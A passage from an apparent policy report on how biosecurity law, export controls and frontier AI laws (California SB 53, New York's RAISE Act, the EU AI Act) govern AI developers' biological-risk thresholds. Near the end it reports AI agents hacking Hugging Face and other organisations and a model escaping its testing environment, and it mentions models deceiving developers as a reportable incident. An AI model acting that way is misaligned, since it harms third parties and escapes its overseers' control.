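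The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model, and the company did add strong safeguards. There is also a real argument for the new wording, since a shortage of experts may be the main thing holding back a weapons programme. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds that scenario reasonable but worries about considering only that one. Thresholds were originally meant to commit a company in advance, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss a result. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar when a pending release prompts the change.

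thezvi also expects companies to act on an obvious danger even when a model is technically below the threshold, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Fable 5. This is reassuring about that release. It also means that the public is relying on the company's good sense more than on its written rule.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the last of which was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments at that time, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance.

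Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, which disclosed the classifier failure. An earlier review suggests that one might have been worthwhile. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research and development. METR's review did not cover the biology section, but Anthropic used the same kind of internal process for both sections.

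### Whether companies keep their commitments

The most systematic study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It used public disclosures to score 16 companies on the promises they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it, so the study measures openness better than safety, and outsiders have the same difficulty in judging whether a company has kept its word.

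Companies have also published safety documents late. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which followed later that month. In May 2025, TechCrunch reported that xAI had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, which xAI published that August. These delays were short, but anyone deciding whether to use a model before its safety report comes out has to decide without that information.

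Weaker promises are a more serious problem than late ones. In February, Anthropic decided to replace its commitments to pause. A version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before 2026 had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", but version 3.4 has no section of that name. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce such a change publicly, but the clause means that the least careful developer could affect the standards of the others.

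Parts of the record are good. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. This is useful, but a company's report on itself cannot settle whether it has complied. The August risk report is better evidence, because Anthropic publicly corrected its earlier assessment in it. thezvi, who criticises much of that report, credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

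### The case for flexible rules

Developers defend their control over these rules by arguing that the science moves faster than legislation. OpenAI says it uses the *Preparedness Framework* to advance the study of severe risks and to reflect its evolving practices, and that the document does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Those thresholds may become outdated. A June 2026 legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would cover large developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may need less computation over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

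Anthropic launched Fable 5's classifier in June, knowing that it would block many harmless questions, and replaced it within two months. If a statute had prescribed the June version, patients and students would probably have waited much longer for the correction.

This argument is convincing for the design of safeguards, where engineers learn from mistakes and need to act on them quickly, but much less so for thresholds. Anthropic faced no comparable urgency when it redefined its novel-weapons threshold in May, and an outside reviewer could have examined the new wording before it took effect. A legislature could leave classifiers to the engineers but require a company to give notice and reasons before it relaxes its definition of a dangerous model.

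## What biosecurity law covers and where it stops

Anthropic could redefine its threshold for novel weapons without anyone's permission because no American biosecurity law governed the decision. Several of those laws carry prison sentences, including one with a maximum of life. But each applies only to specific acts, such as possessing a listed microbe, making a weapon, exporting controlled material or taking a federal grant. Whether a law applies to an AI developer depends on whether providing software, or advice from a model, can count as one of those acts.

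### Listed agents

The Federal Select Agent Program rests on a statute that Congress passed in 2002, the year after someone sent anthrax through the US mail. The program applies to anyone who possesses, uses or transfers any of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins. The lists in *Select Agents and Toxins*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), include Ebola virus, ricin and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. They also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents, and some DNA and RNA from which a person could make a listed virus or toxin.

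A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or its counterpart in the Department of Agriculture. It must train its staff, keep an inventory, immediately report any theft or loss, and admit inspectors who arrive without notice. It also needs permission for each transfer and for a few kinds of experiment, including some that would make a listed agent resistant to drugs.

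The health department's inspector general can impose fines for violations. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration also faces up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years for "restricted persons", who include fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes.

A model's output does not count as a select agent. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* gives sequence information as an example of what the rules do not regulate. A laptop that holds the genetic sequence of a listed virus therefore needs no registration, and neither does a model trained on the sequence or able to output it.

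Lists also work poorly for new organisms. They cover a modified version of a listed virus, but not a virus with no listed ancestor until officials add it. In a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the government acknowledged that the regulated agents "do not represent the entirety of the potential risks" from misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA. The advantage of a list is that a laboratory can look up whether it needs to register.

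### Weapons and intent

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It binds governments, not companies or individuals, so each member has to apply the ban to its own people through national law. The United States did so with the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (U.S. Congress, 1990). *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the convention has no mechanism for verifying whether members comply.

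It is a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. Because the crime depends on purpose, the agent does not have to be on a list, and a newly designed virus would count. Attempts, threats and conspiracies are also covered, and the maximum sentence is life in prison.

In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder planned to use it. A separate offence covers the smallpox virus and its close genetic derivatives. Anyone who knowingly makes or possesses them without the health secretary's authority faces at least 25 years in prison.

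The statute covers biological agents, toxins and delivery systems, and an AI model or a design on a screen is none of these. But it also punishes anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to obtain a biological weapon. That wording does not limit assistance to physical materials, so it could cover advice. Under a separate federal law, it is a crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime. It is also a crime to give that information to someone the distributor knows is planning one. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

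Prosecutors would still have to prove what a person at the company knew or intended. When a chatbot answers a stranger's question, its developer usually knows nothing about the exchange. The case would be stronger if staff had identified a customer as a likely weapon-maker and kept the account open. A rule based on knowledge may therefore put a company that monitors its users at greater legal risk than one that doesn't, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

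### Exports

Export controls come closest to regulating what a model produces, because they cover information as well as goods. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items, including certain pathogens and toxins and the unpublished "technology" needed to produce them. The State Department controls military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military use, and the related technical data.

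The rules apply when someone sends controlled information abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export". Either may require a licence, which can take a month or more to get. For many biological technologies, Commerce requires no licence for exports to members of the Australia Group, 43 nations that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Wilfully violating Commerce's rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Commerce also forbids Americans to provide any service, anywhere in the world, that they know may help someone develop or produce biological weapons.

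A model's answer could count as an export. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained only on public documents may combine them into information that no single document contains and that may be controlled. If a public model gave that information to a foreign user, the company that developed or ran the model could be responsible.

The controls have a large exemption, however, for information that is already public. *Published*, the Commerce rule in the eCFR that defines the term, excludes unclassified software or technology from the controls once anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely. Posting it on the internet is enough. The rule makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, but none for biology.

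A developer can therefore probably exempt a biological model from licensing by publishing its weights, while a competitor that keeps its weights private and checks its customers gets no such exemption. This makes little sense as security policy because it favours the kind of release that a developer cannot reverse.

The law is less clear when customers use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department departed from that view on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. That order led Anthropic to suspend both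 models for everyone.

The government's concern was cybersecurity, not biology. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Mayer Brown questions whether the department had the authority to impose them, since Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which it wouldn't need if it already had that power. An Anthropic customer also sued. Still, the government stopped a model within days without a new statute, and it could try the same with a model it considered biologically dangerous.

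The US government has more often responded to AI by controlling equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Its *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) cites the combination of biotechnology with AI and biological design tools, but the controls it announces restrict exports of certain laboratory instruments. The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns advanced chips and servers.

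### Publicly funded research

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread. It also ordered an end to funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern". The White House science office had 120 days to write a lasting policy, which appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

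The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous research by its results instead of by a list of agents, so it would cover work on an AI-designed virus that no official had heard of. Research with a biological agent meets the definition if it could seriously harm society and either seeks any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, or has a substantial risk of producing one. Federal money cannot fund such research. If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, an independent review body must examine it before the agency decides whether to fund it.

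Most of the duties fall on scientists and their institutions. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a project meets the definition, and an official at the institution must certify each application. An institution whose federally funded work has dangerous potential also needs a review committee of at least five experts. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The national review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern.

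Violators face a loss of funding and a ban of up to five years, the same penalties as under the November policy on DNA. Grant terms must also describe compliance as "material" to the government's payment decisions. That word comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who obtains money by a false statement, so a false certification could cost an institution much more than the grant.

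The policy exempts purely computational work, but not proposals that include plans to make or modify a dangerous agent, even if the design came from a computer. The exemption also does not cover work with an "entity of concern", meaning research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a foreign institution or person the government has listed.

For example, a professor with a federal grant may train a model that designs viruses. If the professor wants to build one of those viruses and it could be dangerous, the project needs review first. The professor cannot use the grant for even the computational part if a laboratory in a country of concern would do the work.

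The policy includes an "information hazard" among the possible serious consequences of research and tells scientists to consider informational risks. But its definition of dangerous research begins with work on a biological agent. A dangerous design from a model therefore does not bring a project under the policy until someone plans to build it, although equally dangerous laboratory findings can.

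The policy sets up an interagency group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, so the drafters clearly considered AI and chose to watch it for now. Politics may help explain the choice. Nextgov notes that the administration launched its Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and that biotechnology is one of its priorities.

The policy affects some privately funded research. An institution that takes federal life-sciences funds must check all its life-sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year, it must also report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work funded from other sources. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though a refusal may count against it if it later applies for a grant.

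According to a footnote in the policy, stopping dangerous research at all US organisations would take further legislation. The 2025 executive order had given officials 180 days to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funding and to propose legislation for any powers they lacked. More than fourteen months later, the policy still left this for an interagency group to explore.

### A private company with a model online

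Suppose a small company in Boston uses its investors' money to train a biological AI model that designs proteins and DNA sequences. It has no laboratory and no federal grants. It sells access through a website to customers in several countries, including the detergent maker looking for a cold-water enzyme.

The Select Agent Program does not apply, because the company holds no listed agent and sequence information is not regulated. If the company opened a laboratory to test its designs and made a listed toxin there, it would have to follow the same program rules as a university.

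The biological weapons statute does not apply to the company's ordinary business either. A customer who turned a design into a weapon would be committing a crime, as would an employee who knowingly helped a terrorist group, but the company would not be guilty merely because its model had produced the design.

Export law might apply if the model produces controlled technology for a customer abroad. The detergent maker's enzyme is unlikely to be a problem, but a different request could be. The developer might then need a licence for an answer that no employee had read. To comply, it would have to check the model's output or limit who could ask for what, as with the safeguards described in the previous section. If it published the weights instead, it would probably need no licence for the model.

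The company takes no federal money, so the July 2026 research policy does not bind it. One federal life-sciences grant would oblige it to check all its life-sciences research against the policy's definitions, but the policy would not prohibit its computational work. A university customer that takes federal money would need a review before building a potentially dangerous design. The November 2026 policy on DNA screening would also govern where that customer buys its DNA, but it would not cover the model that generated the sequence.

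Apart from export law, almost every binding biosecurity rule takes effect after the design has left the company. This timing lets the detergent maker get its enzyme without delay, but it is a problem if the customer is dangerous, has private funding and can make DNA on its own premises.

### The United Kingdom and China

Britain has the same basic offence as the United States. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, produce or hold biological agents that have no peaceful justification. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, occupiers must notify the government before keeping or using listed pathogens or toxins on their premises. The government can then require them to improve security.

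The main difference is that Great Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply to private laboratories as well as public ones. A laboratory must assess the risks before it genetically modifies a micro-organism and must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Higher-risk work needs the regulator's consent, and breaches can lead to fines or prison. If the Boston company were in London, its British customers would need to follow these rules when they built its designs, whoever funded the work. The company itself would not, because it doesn't modify organisms.

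China comes closer to having a single biosecurity statute. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 15 April 2021, covers epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology, genetic resources and bioterrorism. It sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. Prohibited research can bring a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if the profits were large. The people responsible can be banned from working in the field, in some cases for life.

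These rules apply whether or not the government funds the work. The law defines biotechnology research broadly, as work to understand, modify, synthesise or use organisms by scientific and engineering methods. Chinese officials could plausibly apply that definition to a company that trains a model to design organisms, although the law has no provisions specifically about AI models.

The Biosecurity Law directly regulates one kind of information, data on China's human genetic resources. Anyone who gives a foreign organisation access to this data must report it beforehand and submit a copy. The rule could affect what data a developer can share or train on, but its purpose is to keep national control of genetic data. It would not stop a model from giving dangerous advice to a user in China.

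### Why the law stops short of models

Biosecurity law mostly applies to materials, places and grants, while AI developers' safeguards apply to information and access. Inspectors can visit a laboratory and compare the contents of its freezers with its inventory, but they have no reason to read its staff's conversations with a chatbot. A developer can screen those conversations with a classifier, but the classifier cannot detect whether the user works in a registered laboratory. Programmes that verify scientists before giving them fuller access to a model are one of the few ways to combine the two kinds of check, but so far companies run them for their own purposes.

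Much of this limit is deliberate. When Congress banned biological weapons in 1990, it said the law was not meant to "restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development". A 1985 directive from President Reagan made it national policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify research where national security required control. Export law likewise exempts published information and fundamental research.

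The US Constitution also protects speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection extends to computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it covers a model's weights or answers, but a law requiring a licence to publish biological software would face a challenge.

Experience with export controls supports the case for caution. Many of the experts who test models for biological dangers are foreign nationals. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that an American tester who shares a model's dangerous answer with a Canadian colleague in San Francisco may be exporting it. Developers with little time before a release may leave foreign experts out or test less. A rule meant to keep weapons information from spreading can therefore make it harder to find out whether a model can provide it. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation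 to do this testing. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls, because a company that could be liable for its model's answers has a reason to test it, but they want an exemption for genuine safety evaluations.

Rules on laboratory work can also do harm. The NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of the 2025 order but warned that it endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats.

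The free speech argument is stronger for scientific papers than for files that a machine can run. Export law already makes this distinction for guns, since a machine-ready file stays controlled even after someone posts it online. A DNA sequence that a benchtop synthesiser can make is similar in some ways, but its function is less obvious than a gun file's. It might encode a toxin or a laundry enzyme, and nobody can reliably tell what every new sequence will do. A similar rule for DNA would therefore have to be narrow, perhaps covering only designs closely related to known threats.

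Concern for research and speech explains much less of why American rules are so light on privately funded laboratories. Growing a dangerous virus is a physical act and carries the same risk whoever pays for it. The US government has said it needs a new statute to stop such work everywhere in the country. Congress could pass one without regulating any model or publication.

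## Laws that make developers publish and follow their safety frameworks

Biosecurity law leaves AI developers mostly free to set their own thresholds for dangerous biology, but a few newer AI laws give those thresholds some legal force. California and New York require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The European Union's AI Act has a similar effect through a code of practice. The two American laws leave most of the framework's content to the company, so a developer can still choose how much it promises.

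### How a promise becomes a duty

xAI's promise that its model would answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions is a convenient example. If the model had answered three in twenty, xAI would have faced some bad publicity. If xAI put the same limit in a framework published under California's law, the state's attorney general could sue it for missing the limit. The number would still be xAI's own, and nothing would have stopped it from choosing a looser one.

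A vague promise is much harder to enforce than a precise one. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had failed to use its judgment. A company that commits to precise limits therefore takes on more legal risk than one that keeps its wording loose. New York's law requires a framework that describes the company's methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, lists the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make.

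They agree with developers that detailed rules quickly become outdated, but add that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. California responded by letting companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and having public bodies check their claims.

Legislators removed much of the checking from California's bill before it passed. A California State Assembly committee's version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors but not employees, and dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry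 had lobbied for a weaker bill and that the bill also lost provisions on liability. New York cut its penalties by a similar proportion. The original maximums there were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### The American laws

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to write a framework, and only they can be fined.

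The framework must address ten subjects, including the company's thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased weights and its use of outside assessors. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments for a new frontier model before or when it releases the model. It can do this in a system card. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model were above the computing limit. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

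The law covers biology through its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ways it lists include giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Fifty people is a low threshold compared with companies' own frameworks, some of which refer to catastrophes without giving a number.

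The law exempts information that anyone can get, "in a substantially similar form", from a source other than an AI model, so it does not cover a model that repeats a textbook. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a model draws on forty papers to diagnose a failed experiment, which is closer to the help that worries biosecurity specialists. Even if all the facts are public, the diagnosis may not appear in any source, and a court could reasonably decide that it was not available in a similar form.

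SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic's discovery that its biological classifiers had not run on contractor platforms for almost a year would probably not have qualified, since the company found no resulting harm. The state may therefore never learn of a near miss in biology unless the company volunteers it or an employee reports it. The law protects employees who assess these risks if they go to the attorney general.

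The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version copies California's computing and revenue limits, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its wording on frameworks. The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one has happened. Large developers must also file a statement of their main owners every two years and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will run the system.

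That office may turn out to be the most important difference between New York's law and California's. It can make rules, including ones that add to what companies must report or publish, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For example, it could ask for more information after an incident without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives and reviews reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, frameworks and incident reports.

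### The European Union's AI Act and its code

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives this threshold, which is a tenth of the American one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it considers the model equally capable. The Act has no revenue threshold.

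Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The Act gives little detail on how to assess and reduce the risks, so most of it is in a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

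The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. This category covers models that make an attack much easier to carry out or much more harmful. As in California, signatories write a "Safety and Security Framework" with their own risk levels, but the code specifies more of its contents. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must divide four jobs among its people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. The framework must describe who does each job, and the company must give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. California requires only a description of the company's "internal governance practices".

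| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | General-purpose, above 10²⁶ operations | Same | General-purpose with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue limit for the full duties | Above $500 million a year | Same | None |
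| Biological risk | Expert-level help with a weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Making biological attacks or accidents much easier to cause or more harmful |
| Change to the framework | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Code: send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Code: two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
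| Who enforces | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office, part of the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The higher of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; withdrawal of the model |

The maximum fines are much larger in Europe than in California. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California, which is less than half an hour's revenue. An attorney general could allege several violations at once, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would also do it some damage. Still, a $1 million fine is unlikely to change when a company launches a model.

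### When a company lowers its own threshold

Anthropic's May 2026 change to its novel-weapons threshold is a good test of how much these laws constrain developers. In the company's judgment, Mythos 5 fell below the new threshold, but it would probably have crossed the old one.

If a company weakened a threshold in a framework covered by SB 53, it would almost certainly not have broken the law. The statute requires the company to have thresholds and follow them, but lets it rewrite them. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its new wording and gave a reason, which is about all that California requires. Neither California nor New York requires advance notice, so a company may weaken a threshold, release a model under it and explain the change afterwards.

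However, a company that released a model in breach of its old framework and then changed the text would already have committed a violation. It would also violate the law if its published justification were materially false, unless it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

An extreme change to a framework might also violate the law. The statute requires the framework to describe thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it defines that risk. If a company deleted biology from its framework, or set its threshold at a million deaths, the attorney general could argue that the framework no longer met the law's requirements. The company would reply that the law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" the subject. A court would have to decide, and the company would probably win if the change were moderate, like Anthropic's.

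The result would be the same under New York's current statute. The state's new office might demand a fuller explanation of such changes, but it probably could not set a minimum threshold, because Wiley Rein describes its rule-making power in terms of reporting and publication.

A company in the EU could follow its own framework and still break the law, because the Act requires it to assess and reduce systemic risk whatever the framework contains. If the AI Office thought a lowered threshold left a dangerous model without enough protection, it could ask for access to the model, run its own evaluation and order stronger safeguards. The company could still argue that its new threshold had a stronger scientific basis, and the officials would need enough expertise to respond.

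A company that keeps one framework for legal compliance and another for its own decisions, as OpenAI does, could put its firmest promises in the second and argue that only the first is enforceable. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general would have a decent argument that both documents qualify. Either way, the law's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk would apply to both.

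### Why smaller biological developers are mostly outside

Legislators wrote these laws with the companies behind the leading chatbots in mind. A specialised biological model can fall outside the American laws for any of several reasons, and often all of them apply.

The first obstacle is computing power. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters times the amount of training data. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters. That comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the American limit and a fifth of the European one. Evo 2 is among the largest biological models, and most of the others are far smaller.

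More computing power would not necessarily bring such a model under the law. SB 53 covers models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that reads and writes only DNA might meet that description if tasks within biology count as a wide range, but a court could easily find it too narrow. The same problem arises in Europe, where the Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. Requiring models to be general also exempts specialised models from large companies. Google's AlphaFold 3, for example, is probably not a frontier model under SB 53.

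The $500 million revenue threshold also excludes the Boston protein-design company from the previous section and most of the research groups that build biological models. New York exempts its colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. A small firm that adapted a very large open-weight model for biology would probably remain outside SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used.

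The exclusions sensibly protect small developers. A five-person university group could not produce quarterly risk summaries, and California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. They also acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The number of biological tools is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

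California has a procedure for updating its limits, but it is unlikely to bring in small models that are unusually good at designing toxins. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and the legislature then decides. The department's instructions are to keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and at well-resourced companies, and these small models fit neither description.

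Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, criticise the use of computing power as a legal threshold more generally. Regulators like it because it is easy to define and measure, but Wang and colleagues consider it a poor proxy for many of the harms a model may cause. They would rather regulate particular uses and the whole chain of events that leads to harm, which in biology would include the DNA supplier and the laboratory. The argument for a computing limit is that developers can work out before training whether the law will apply. A limit based on dangerous abilities would target the danger more directly, but developers might not know whether a model was covered until it was finished.

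Computing limits can differ by type of model. The 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general limit. Training Evo 2 took about twenty times that many operations. The limit ended when the order was revoked in January 2025, and none of the three laws has replaced it.

### Enforcement so far

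The first serious cases have concerned hacking. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, in an early test of the new laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake.

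Despite the gap in SB 53, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The gap makes it less likely that the investigation will lead to a penalty under SB 53.

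The EU has also started by asking questions. Its AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists these as demanding documents, getting access to models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to keep the powers for when talking is not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

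By October the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a developer's testing environment. The same doubt could matter in biology if a company's staff misused an unreleased model. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly covers risks from internal use.

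In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups, who point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office may lack the staff to do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, one of the letter's organisers, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

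None of these inquiries is about biological weapons, and the only known enforcement so far has been questions and subpoenas. It is too early to call that a failure, since Europe's enforcement powers are only four months old and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

### Negligence and misleading statements

Older law can also give a framework legal force, and it has no computing or revenue thresholds. Anyone injured by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence. They must show that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this caused the injury.

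A published framework is useful evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care, because courts generally let juries consider a company's own safety rules and its industry's customs when deciding what such care required. A victim's lawyer could show the jury a promise the developer had broken, while a developer that had kept its promises would present the framework in its defence. That would help but might not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugboat companies provided them. By the same reasoning, a court could find that AI developers' usual precautions were too weak.

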